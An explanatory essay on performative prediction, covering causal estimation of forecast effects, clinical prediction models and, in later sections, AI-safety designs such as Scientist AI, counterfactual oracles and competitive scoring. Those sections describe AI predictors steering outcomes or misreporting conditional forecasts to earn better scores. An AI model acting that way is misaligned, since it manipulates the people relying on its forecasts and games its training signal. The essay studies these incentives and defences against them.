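The evidence that deployed models have caused harm is weaker than the argument that they can. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used numerical experiments, with no patient data. They found harmful models whose AUC stayed steady or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme. Their concern applies to a real practice, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who are likely to do badly, but they do not measure whether this has caused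 deaths. Fybish and Susnjak cite research in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affected survival, but they do not identify a deployed model as the cause.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model as if it were a treatment, by giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the best test, but warn that it can take several years, and by then changes in patients and medical practice may have made the model outdated.

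## Estimating what a prediction causes

A randomised trial can show whether using a model helps or harms people, but it does not show what would happen if the model's predictions changed. To work that out, an analyst can model the outcome as a function of both the hidden quantity and the announced prediction. For the bank in the loan example, this means replacing the fixed default rate with

P(default | do(q)) = θ + cq

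where θ is the base rate and c is the strength of the forecast's effect. The true values are 0.30 and 0.25, but the bank knows neither.

If the bank always announces 0.40, its records reveal only the sum θ + 0.40c, which is 0.40. Suppose that it instead announces 0.2 for a random half of its loans and 0.8 for the rest. The default rates are then 0.35 and 0.50, which gives two equations for the two unknowns:

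θ + 0.2c = 0.35
θ + 0.8c = 0.50
c = (0.50 − 0.35) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25
θ = 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.30

Choosing forecasts that are far apart makes the estimate of c more precise. With 1,000 loans at each of these forecasts, the standard error is about 0.04. With forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45, it would be about 0.22, almost as large as the effect, and the bank would need about 36 times as many loans to get the same precision.

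The bank cannot tell from two forecasts whether the effect is linear. It could check by also announcing a forecast of 0.5. If the effect is linear, the default rate should then be 0.425.

The forecast also varied between rounds of the bank's retraining, but records from those rounds are less reliable. If a recession had begun between two rounds, the analyst would attribute defaults caused by the recession to the higher forecast. Assigning forecasts at random to loans made at the same time avoids this confounder.

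### Borrowers who differ

Most models give different predictions for different people, based on recorded features such as income or debt. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, define the quantity to estimate in this case as

M(x, q) = E[Y | X = x, do(prediction = q)]

M(x, q) is the average outcome for people with features x if the model's prediction for them is q. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, this average is a probability. An analyst who knows M can evaluate a new model before anyone uses it, by calculating the model's prediction for each person and using M to look up the average outcome that would follow.

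In the causal graph, the features influence both the prediction and the outcome, and the prediction influences the outcome. The graph requires three assumptions. Predictions do not change people's features, so nobody closes a credit line to get a better score. The model affects outcomes only through its predictions. A prediction about one person or firm does not affect any other, which would be false if one firm's default bankrupted its suppliers.

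Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate M by training a second model on old records to predict each person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. They call this "predicting from predictions".

The method requires records of the predictions. Without them, an analyst can learn only how often people with given features defaulted under the old model, and that rate changes when a new model replaces the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the resulting error grows with the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome, c, and with the distance between the two models' predictions. For squared error, the extra error is c² times the average squared difference between the predictions. If c is 0.25 and the bank's forecast drops from 0.40 to 0.20, the analyst still expects 40% of borrowers to default but only 35% do, so the extra error is 0.25² × 0.20² = 0.0025.

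Few benchmark datasets include the predictions that people received. A bank that kept its old model and the borrowers' features could recover the predictions by running the model again, but only if the model had no random element and nobody had overridden its forecasts. Overrides can also cause confounding that logging the adjusted forecasts would not remove. If loan officers adjusted some forecasts after meeting the borrowers, their unrecorded impressions would influence those forecasts and also be correlated with default, because both the impressions and default would depend on the borrowers' real reliability.

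### When the records are enough

Estimating M requires logging predictions, but the logs may not be enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the logs cannot determine M without further assumptions.

For example, let x be a firm's level of debt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose its true chance of default is 0.10 + 0.40x + 0.25q, and the bank's model announces q = 0.20 + 0.40x. The default rate in the records is then 0.15 + 0.50x. An analyst could explain it in any of these ways:

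| Explanation | Default rate | Prediction for x = 1 if the bank announces 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and the forecast both matter (true) | 0.10 + 0.40x + 0.25q | 0.55 |
| Only debt matters | 0.15 + 0.50x | 0.65 |
| Only the forecast matters | −0.10 + 1.25q | 0.15 |

All three formulas fit the old records perfectly. The forecasts in those records range from 0.2 to 0.6, but firms with the same debt always received the same forecast, so the analyst cannot separate the forecast's effect from that of debt.

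The last column shows that including the logged forecast can increase the error. For the most indebted firms, an analyst who ignores the forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points, while one who attributes everything to it is wrong by 40. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that combined census income data with a formula for the prediction's effect. When the records could not separate the two influences, the model given the logged prediction relied on it entirely. It then did worse on a new model's predictions than a model trained without predictions.

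The most dependable remedy is to randomise the predictions. If the bank adds a little noise to each forecast, some firms with the same debt will receive forecasts of 0.35 and others 0.45, and their default rates will differ by 0.025. The analyst can then estimate M for every combination of features and prediction that had some chance of occurring. The analyst can evaluate a new model only if the old one had some chance of making each of the new model's predictions for cases with the same features. With only a little noise, the analyst can therefore evaluate only small changes to the model, unless they assume a formula for M, such as a straight line. Some organisations already add noise to their outputs to protect privacy, and that noise would serve the same purpose.

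Randomising a bank's forecasts would mean randomising interest rates, which lending regulations currently prevent, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note. In other settings, random predictions could harm users or make the service less valuable. Other sources of randomness can sometimes substitute for random predictions. If the prediction affects people only through a later decision, such as whether to admit a student, it is enough for that decision to be partly random. Errors in measuring the features can also help, provided the analyst knows how those errors arise. For instance, a student's test score varies by luck around the ability that determines later grades.

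Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also give two conditions under which a model with no random element is enough. One applies when the model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the bank's model announces 0.20 + 0.40x², while the analyst knows that debt affects default in a straight line and that the forecast's effect is also linear. The recorded default rate is then

0.10 + 0.40x + 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.40x²) = 0.15 + 0.40x + 0.10x²

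If debt's own effect is linear, the curve can only have come from the forecast, so the forecast's effect must be 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The records would look identical if the forecast had no effect and debt's effect were curved. The method replaces randomisation with an assumption about the shape of debt's effect, which cannot be tested with these records.

The other condition is that predictions jump between a few values while the features vary smoothly. Suppose the bank announces a forecast of 0.2 for firms with debt below 0.5 and 0.6 for the rest. Firms just below and just above this line are almost alike, but their forecasts differ by 0.4, so their default rates should differ by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity, measures the forecast's effect for firms near the line. To extend the result to other firms, the analyst has to assume that the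 effects of debt and the forecast add together.

In the simulations, each of these conditions allowed the second model to predict outcomes under a new model about as well as if it had been trained on data from that model. Even slight noise was enough. But the simulated effects followed the formulas that the method assumes, so the results do not show how often effects in real lending or medical records would follow them.

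### Variation that comes from the users

An outside auditor usually cannot randomise a platform's predictions, and the platform may be unwilling to. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) show that unpredictable changes in people's behaviour can sometimes provide the variation that randomisation would have created. They consider a platform that repeatedly adapts to its users, such as a video service that recommends videos based on what each person has watched.

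Past viewing confounds estimates of the recommendations' effect because it influences both the recommendations and future viewing. But the platform also bases its recommendations on earlier ones, to avoid overreacting to a single week, which makes it possible to compare cases with similar past viewing but different recommendations.

Suppose a viewer's expected hours this week are half of last week's hours plus 0.2 hours for each recommendation. The number of recommendations is last week's hours plus half the previous number. Two viewers each watched 10 hours last week but had previously received different numbers of recommendations.

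| | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recommendations | 4 | 8 |
| Hours last week | 10 | 10 |
| New recommendations | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Expected hours this week | 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 | 5 + 2.8 = 7.8 |

The second viewer receives two more recommendations and watches for 0.4 hours more, so each recommendation adds 0.2 hours. The platform's rule is deterministic, but chance events, such as a new trend or a week of illness, changed what people watched and made this comparison possible. One such event led to different earlier recommendations for the two viewers, and another made their hours equal again the following week.

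Cheng and colleagues prove that an auditor without a formula for the effects needs enough outside variation in several consecutive periods and a platform that responds suitably to it. If the effects are linear, a single disturbance can be enough if the auditor observes its consequences for longer. In the example, a platform that based its recommendations only on last week's hours would give both viewers the same number, so the auditor could not make the comparison.

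The method also assumes that the chance events are independent over time and that only the recent past matters. If the second viewer has a lasting interest that last week's hours don't reveal, it could explain both the earlier recommendations and this week's extra viewing. Cheng and colleagues suggest including such interests in each user's description, but an auditor can include only what is in the records.

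### Learning from a forecast alone

So far, the analyst has had the records, but a doctor who uses a prediction model usually sees only its forecast for the current patient. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) study what a perfectly rational doctor would learn from that forecast in *2-Step Agent*. They consider models that predict a patient's outcome without taking the planned treatment as an input. The doctor first uses the forecast to update beliefs about the patients in the training data, including how well the treatment worked for them, and then chooses a treatment for the new patient.

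Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. If the patients in its training data received minimal treatment, a stronger treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the strongest treatment available, palliative care might be kinder. A doctor could therefore make opposite decisions from the same prediction, depending on how they believe the earlier patients were treated.

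A doctor can also be unsure which belief to revise. A forecast of two months would surprise a doctor who believed that treated patients live for 6 to 12 months and that the training data contained only treated patients. Perhaps some of those patients went untreated, or perhaps the treatment works less well than the doctor thought. After the update, the doctor's beliefs about past treatment and about its effect are correlated, because evidence for one explanation would make the other less likely.

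Nyberg and colleagues construct an example in which one perfectly calibrated model fits opposite treatment effects. Let x be a patient's health score, and measure doses relative to a standard dose, so that −1 is one unit below standard. The average outcome is x plus the dose times the treatment's effect per unit, and higher outcomes are better. In one case, past patients received an average dose of 1 and each unit improved the outcome by 1. In the other, they received an average dose of −1 and each unit worsened it by 1.

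| | Treatment helps | Treatment harms |
|---|---|---|
| Average past dose | 1 | −1 |
| Effect of each unit | +1 | −1 |
| Average contribution to past outcomes | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 × −1 = 1 |
| Calibrated forecast for a patient with x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome for this patient with a dose of 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Outcome for this patient with a dose of 0 | 1 | 1 |

Past health scores and outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds, so we could not tell the worlds apart by making the model more accurate or better calibrated. We can learn only the product of the average dose and the effect from the forecast, just as we could learn only the sum of the base rate and the forecast's effect from the bank's records at a single forecast.

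Now suppose that the treatment really helps. The doctor at first expects each unit to improve the outcome by 1, and will give a dose of 1 if the expected improvement is more than 0.5. Without the model, the doctor would make the right choice. But the doctor also wrongly believes, with certainty, that the average past dose was −1. A forecast of 2 for a patient with x = 1 then implies that

2 = 1 + effect × (−1), so effect = −1

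The doctor withholds the treatment, and the patient's expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. If the model's developers had disclosed the true average dose of 1, the same calculation would have given an effect of +1, and the doctor would have correctly given the treatment.

This doctor reasons correctly from the forecast. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that making users more rational would not prevent this kind of harm. Correct information about how the past patients were treated would help, and recent reporting guidelines for prediction models already ask developers to provide it.

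### The simulated doctor

Nyberg and colleagues then simulated a more realistic version. A patient's expected survival in months was 12 minus a tenth of their body weight, plus one month for each unit of chemotherapy. Past doctors gave heavier patients higher doses. For each simulated forecast, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 past patients to predict survival from weight, and a doctor then chose a dose of 10 or 20 units for a new patient. The doctor gave the higher dose only if it was expected to add more than five months. The true gain was ten months, so the higher dose was always the right choice.

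The doctor could not see the training data, so an exact update would have to average over every possible group of 1,000 patients. Nyberg and colleagues prove that in this linear setting, two random quantities can replace the whole group without changing the result, which made the simulation practical.

A patient with a body weight of 80 shows how a wrong belief leads to harm. Past patients of this weight received 12 units on average, so a well-trained model predicts about 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. A doctor who thinks they received 30 units will reason roughly as follows:

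16 = 12 − 8 + effect × 30, so effect = 0.4 months per unit

Ten more units would then seem to add only four months, so the doctor gives the lower dose and the patient loses ten months of expected survival. Before seeing the forecast, the doctor had the right belief about the treatment and would have given the higher dose.

The doctor's error has to be large to cause this harm. By the same rough calculation, a doctor who thought that past patients received 20 units would estimate the effect at 0.6 months and still choose correctly. The doctor would choose wrongly only after believing that the dose was above 24 units, twice the true dose. A different threshold or a weaker treatment would leave less room for error.

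The forecast could also help. When the doctor was wrong about the treatment's effect but right about everything else, the forecast corrected the belief and often improved the decision. In other runs, the doctor was wrong about patients' average weight. This did no harm when the model was well designed, but it could do harm when the model lacked a constant term and so did not fit the data properly. Adding patient characteristics, up to 32, made almost no difference.

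These results show that a forecast can mislead a rational user, but not how often forecasts mislead real doctors. All the patients were simulated, the effects were linear, and each doctor learned from only one forecast. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that before introducing a model, a hospital could ask its doctors what they believe about past treatment, simulate their decisions, and train those whose beliefs would lead to harm. They acknowledge that someone would first have to test whether human doctors update their beliefs roughly as the simulation assumes.

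### Predictions as interventions in the Scientist AI design

An AI system that predicts the effects of its own answers is vulnerable to self-delusion, and may also overlook how those answers affect the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, Scientist AI, meant to avoid both problems. Its central part, the Predictor, outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. Training should bring Q close to the posterior of an ideal Bayesian who has seen a fixed dataset.

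The dataset can record a direct measurement as a fact, but it records most text as something a particular source said. If a loan officer wrote that a firm was likely to default, the Predictor can use that opinion as evidence about the firm, because the officer may have had relevant information.

The Predictor's own answers need different treatment. In the design, each answer that the system releases is a separate variable in the causal model of the world. To ask about the effect of announcing q, the user or the surrounding program poses a query of the form

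Q(y | x, do(prediction = q))

Bengio and colleagues require that this intervention change the Predictor's beliefs only about the future. They define the past to include everything that could have influenced the training data. For the bank, this includes the base rate θ, which influenced the recorded loans. A Predictor that has learned the right values from those records should raise the probability of default to 0.50 when estimating the effect of announcing 0.8, but leave its estimate of θ at 0.30.

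This rule also corrected the model in the clinic, and Bengio and colleagues cite the 2021 DeepMind report on self-delusion as a source for it. A Predictor that conditioned on the announcement could infer that the borrowers were unreliable, because an informed officer would rarely have announced 0.8 for reliable ones.

The outcomes that follow an announcement contain information about θ, but they are not part of the data that trained the Predictor. Once observed, they can be added to a larger dataset for a later training run. That dataset would also need to include the announced forecasts, as in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' method.

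The Predictor cannot learn how strong an effect is from the notation alone. Suppose every loan in the dataset had a forecast of 0.40, and the Predictor considers two explanations equally likely. Either the base rate is 0.30 and the forecast's effect is 0.25q, or the base rate is 0.40 and the forecast has no effect. If it announced 0.8, the default rate would be 0.50 under the first explanation and 0.40 under the second, so a correct Bayesian answer is 0.45. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The Predictor could learn from these how to handle such effects in general, but the bank would still need varied forecasts to measure the effect on its own borrowers.

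### Keeping consequences out of training

A Predictor that can foresee the effects of its answers could also learn to choose answers for those effects. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a token that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step is to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so every announcement in this range is correct. The Predictor could steer the token to position 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the token is left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 10, and all its forecasts would still be calibrated.

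Their remedy is consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding, penalising or selecting a Predictor because of what happens, or would be expected to happen, when people receive its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences. The rule excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results and choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy after release. A bank that adjusted its forecast step by step to find the performative optimum would break the rule, because it would be selecting forecasts partly for making borrowers easier to predict.

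The formal definition uses swaps between possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin next year, a swap can exchange heads and tails. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer before and after every such swap, provided that the question changes in the same way. A training process is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes how likely each update is. A rule that rewarded Predictors for causing heads would not be consequence-invariant, because after the swap it would reward them for causing tails.

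In the token example, left and right can be swapped around position 0. If a consequence-invariant Predictor pulled the token towards 10 from some positions, it would have to pull it equally towards −10 from the mirror-image positions, so it could not bring the token to 10 from everywhere. It could still steer the token to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

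The rule applies to the Predictor, but the surrounding program may openly consider consequences. For example, the program can withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The program can also use criteria that people can inspect to choose among several answers that would each come true.

### What has been proved and what remains to be built

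Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. The posterior is a ratio of two prior probabilities, each of which includes the dataset. A swap doesn't change the dataset, which is in the past, and by definition it doesn't change the prior probabilities, so the ratio stays the same. An inaccurate Predictor can also have this property, such as one that answers 0.5 to everything.

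A real Predictor would only approximate the posterior, so they also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. But the theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours those errors. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem does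 not prove them.

Whoever builds the system must ensure that an intervention can change beliefs about the future but not about the past. Bengio and colleagues note that queries containing do(prediction = q) are, strictly speaking, outside the formal language they define, and they leave a fully rigorous treatment for later. They argue only informally that a training process with the formal symmetry would never reward Predictors for their consequences, and they leave how exactly the two properties are related to future work.

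| Part of the design | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor | Proved, given an assumption about training |
| Interventions change beliefs only about the future | Required |
| No training signal from the consequences of answers | Required |
| Conversion of raw text into facts and attributed claims | Required, with examples but no complete algorithm |
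| A trained Scientist AI | No results reported |

*The Scientist AI*, an undated LawZero essay by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes work on the design as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero is the organisation developing the design. The training question in the essay is how likely the event would be if the system answered q, even if the system may actually give a different answer. Repeating the question for different values of q separates the system's forecast of the event from its choice of what to announce.

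Fornasiere and colleagues call getting accurate answers to these questions an open problem. This is hard partly because the system releases at most one answer to each query, so nobody observes what would have happened after the others. A bank can announce different forecasts for many similar borrowers and compare what happens. For a question that arises only once, such as whether a particular warning would prevent a war, there may be no similar cases, so the answer has to rest on the system's causal model.

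## Choosing among predictions that would each come true

Even a model that knew the effect of every possible announcement would still have to choose one. Write g(q) for the probability of an event y if the model announces the probability q. The obvious requirement is that the announcement be correct once people have heard it:

q = P(y | do(announce q)) = g(q)

A prediction that meets this condition is self-consistent. For the bank's loans, g(q) = 0.30 + 0.25q, so only q = 0.40 meets it. In other problems, no prediction or several predictions meet the condition, so it does not determine what to announce.

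### When a self-consistent prediction exists

In 1954, two papers, one by Simon and the other by Grunberg and Modigliani, used L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a public prediction can be correct even if people react to it. When the prediction is a single probability q, g(q) is the event's probability after q is published. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1. The gap g(q) − q is therefore zero or positive at q = 0, and zero or negative at q = 1. If g is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must be zero for at least one value of q, and publishing that value gives a correct prediction. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to probabilities for several outcomes.

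*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. One objection is that social quantities are not continuous. An electorate of 100 can produce only 101 different vote shares, so as the announced share rises, the actual share changes in jumps and may never equal it. This matters less for forecasts of probabilities, which can change smoothly even if votes cannot. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of market exchange under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

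If the probability of an outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there can be no forecast that would come true. This was the case for the road where a jam was certain if the forecast was below 0.50 and impossible otherwise. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 1/2. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain.

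A forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing the announcement at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose probability is q + 0.01 if the forecast q is at most 0.5, and q − 0.01 if q is higher. No single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to decide between announcing 0.500 and 0.501, the event's probability is 0.510 after the first announcement and 0.491 after the second. The average probability is then 0.5005, which equals the average announcement.

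Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can find predictions of this kind efficiently without knowing g. The method starts from an algorithm designed to stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. For each number it might announce next, one such algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to similar cases with similar forecasts. It then announces a number for which the total is zero, meaning that past errors in the two directions cancel out. If its forecasts have been too low even near 1, it announces 1, and if they have been too high even near 0, it announces 0.

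After n rounds, the forecaster has n slightly different forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Earlier methods required outcomes to respond smoothly to the forecast, so they don't cover schools that help every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off.

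The guarantee covers averages over a chosen collection of tests, not each forecast. In the coin-toss example, every forecast is wrong by one percentage point. Like some of the stable forecasts described earlier, these are about as inaccurate as forecasts of the event can be. Their average squared error is about 0.25, and always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce it to 0.01.

### Three correct answers for one startup

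Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig models the reaction as

g(q) = q − (25/36)(q − 0.1)(q − 0.8)(q − 0.9)(3q + 1)

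The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of these predictions would come true.

| Announced chance of success | Actual chance of success | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The prediction of 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announces 0.75, the actual chance is about 0.74, and an oracle that keeps retraining on the results will drift down to 0.1. If it starts from 0.85, it will drift up to 0.9. This cannot happen at the bank, where the forecast's effect is weak enough that retraining always leads to 0.40.

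Retraining does settle on an answer, and the starting point determines which one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an advantage, because the model is not selecting the outcome to serve a goal. But the founder's prospects then depend on where retraining happened to start, and anyone who can set the starting point can decide the outcome.

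### What a score for accuracy rewards

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to use a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing what they believe, as long as the announcement does not affect the outcome. Squared error is one such rule, where a lower error is a better score.

If the announcement does affect the outcome, the same rule also rewards making the outcome easier to predict. A correct forecast of q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true. The expected error is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the two forecasts score equally, although the bank would probably survive after the first and probably fail after the second.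 If the lowest forecast that would come true were 0.2, with an expected error of 0.16, the AI would score best by forecasting 0.9 and making a run likely.

The forecast with the best score may not be self-consistent, as with the bank's optimum of 0.35. In the table for the startup, announcing certain failure or certain success gives the lowest error, although the actual chances of success are then 5% and 95%, respectively. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some reactions, including some with only one self-consistent forecast. They also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities, each a list of five numbers, was 0.10.

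For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the discrepancy as small as we like, but it has to give accuracy exponentially more weight as the forecast rises. To keep the bank's forecast within one percentage point of the default rate, such a rule would weight accuracy about 65 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. The best-scoring forecast would then be 0.413, and 40.3% of borrowers would default. With several self-consistent forecasts, the rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the discrepancy arbitrarily small.

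Whether real predictors would exploit this depends on how developers train and select them. *Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, argued that a powerful predictor would pick whichever self-consistent prediction it could score best on. In an extreme case, the prediction might be a speech that made its listeners behave very predictably. The author later withdrew the argument as it applied to ordinary training. Suppose a model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30%, and each prediction comes true. The data then contain 70% A and 30% B, so training does not push the model towards B, even if B is easier to predict in detail.

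The retraction does not cover every kind of training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways the problem could arise. A model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores, or developers might keep whichever models score best after release. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once its predictions affect events. Bengio and colleagues exclude selection by real-world results from their training process for this reason; without such a rule, good scores are not evidence that a predictor does not influence events.

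### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an oracle whose reward never depends on the effect of its answer. They call it a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S.
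3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by announcing the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads o when E occurs, so that value does not depend on o and there is exactly one best answer. The oracle would gain nothing by persuading people to act, because it receives no reward when they can read its answer.

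Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was erased before anyone read it, the company's profit was between 0 and 25. When people read the prediction, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from the erased cases, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the public predictions. For a company that would earn 6 without a prediction, the network learned to predict 6, and the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the prediction was public. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5. Averaged over all the companies, a perfectly trained network has a squared error of about 19 on its public predictions.

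Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, when the founder who asks the question will read it. If the startup's chance of success without any forecast is 0.4, the oracle outputs 0.4. Investors read this and hesitate, and the actual chance falls to 0.31.

This objection is strong for a founder deciding whether to continue, but weak for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that will prove false because we acted on them. A city that asks whether a levee will fail wants to know what will happen if the city does nothing. The paper also proposes a version in which erasures occur only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

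The original design can make training data hard to collect, because the oracle learns only from the erased cases. If 1% of answers are erased, it gets one training example per hundred questions. The erased cases must also produce a real outcome. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to give the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) later showed that the design does not need a reward, because a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can answer the same counterfactual question.

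Other oracles can undermine the protection. If people respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the original oracle is predicting a world in which they read the other oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. This rule is hard to enforce if many organisations run their own oracles and erase answers at different times. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that safety depends on exactly which counterfactual the designers use, and that the ones we have some idea how to implement are less safe than some others.

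### Forecasting each decision separately

If a forecast affects events only through someone's decision, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues show that this solves the epidemic problem. The forecaster announces that a large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements stay true whatever the government does. Climate scientists make separate forecasts like these when they give a range of temperatures for each emissions scenario.

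Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal graph alone guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the decision blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome, so that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. The bank's interest rate blocks every such path. For the startup, forecasts conditional on the investment would not be enough, because the announcement also affects how hard people work.

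Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to influence events. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for product A and 25% for product B, as in an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work. If the forecaster reports both correctly, the company launches A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company launches B, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because the company never launches A.

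Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. In some cases, a forecaster can even get the best score only by giving a false forecast for the decision actually taken. They describe two ways to change the forecaster's incentives.

One approach is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If success is worth $1 million to the company, a forecaster who receives a share of it will want the company to launch A. That share alone does not reward accuracy, since a forecast of 90% for A would lead to the same launch. The company can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as it is too small to make the wrong launch worthwhile for the forecaster. But someone has to state in advance what every outcome is worth and know roughly how much the best options differ in value.

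The other is to penalise only the avoidable part of the error. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster gains from steering only through p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Removing that term leaves (f − p)², which is zero for any correct forecast, however uncertain the event. Nobody knows p, but the company can estimate (f − p)² without bias if it sees at least two outcomes for each decision under the same forecast. This is possible for a bank with thousands of loans but not for a founder with one startup. The method also applies to unconditional forecasts, but it does not choose among self-consistent ones. For the startup, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all get a perfect score.

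### Making predictors compete

Hudson removes the incentive to steer by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each one receives its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. An outcome that is easier to predict would raise all the predictors' accuracy scores equally, so a predictor gains nothing by steering towards it.

In the product example, suppose two predictors both report 20% for A and 25% for B. The company launches B and both score zero. If one of them instead reports the true 50% for A, the company launches A, because it acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each product. The accurate predictor then has an expected squared error of 0.25 and its rival 0.34, which gives the accurate one a score of +0.09. The pair of false reports was therefore not an equilibrium, in which no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own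 report.

Hudson proves that with this decision rule, the company takes the best option in every equilibrium, and every predictor reports the true probabilities for that option. The predictors have no reason to misreport the probabilities for the other options, but also little reason to be exact. If the company chooses partly at random among the options it finds acceptable, it can get accurate reports on all of them. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum if it treats the options, outcomes and predictors symmetrically, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

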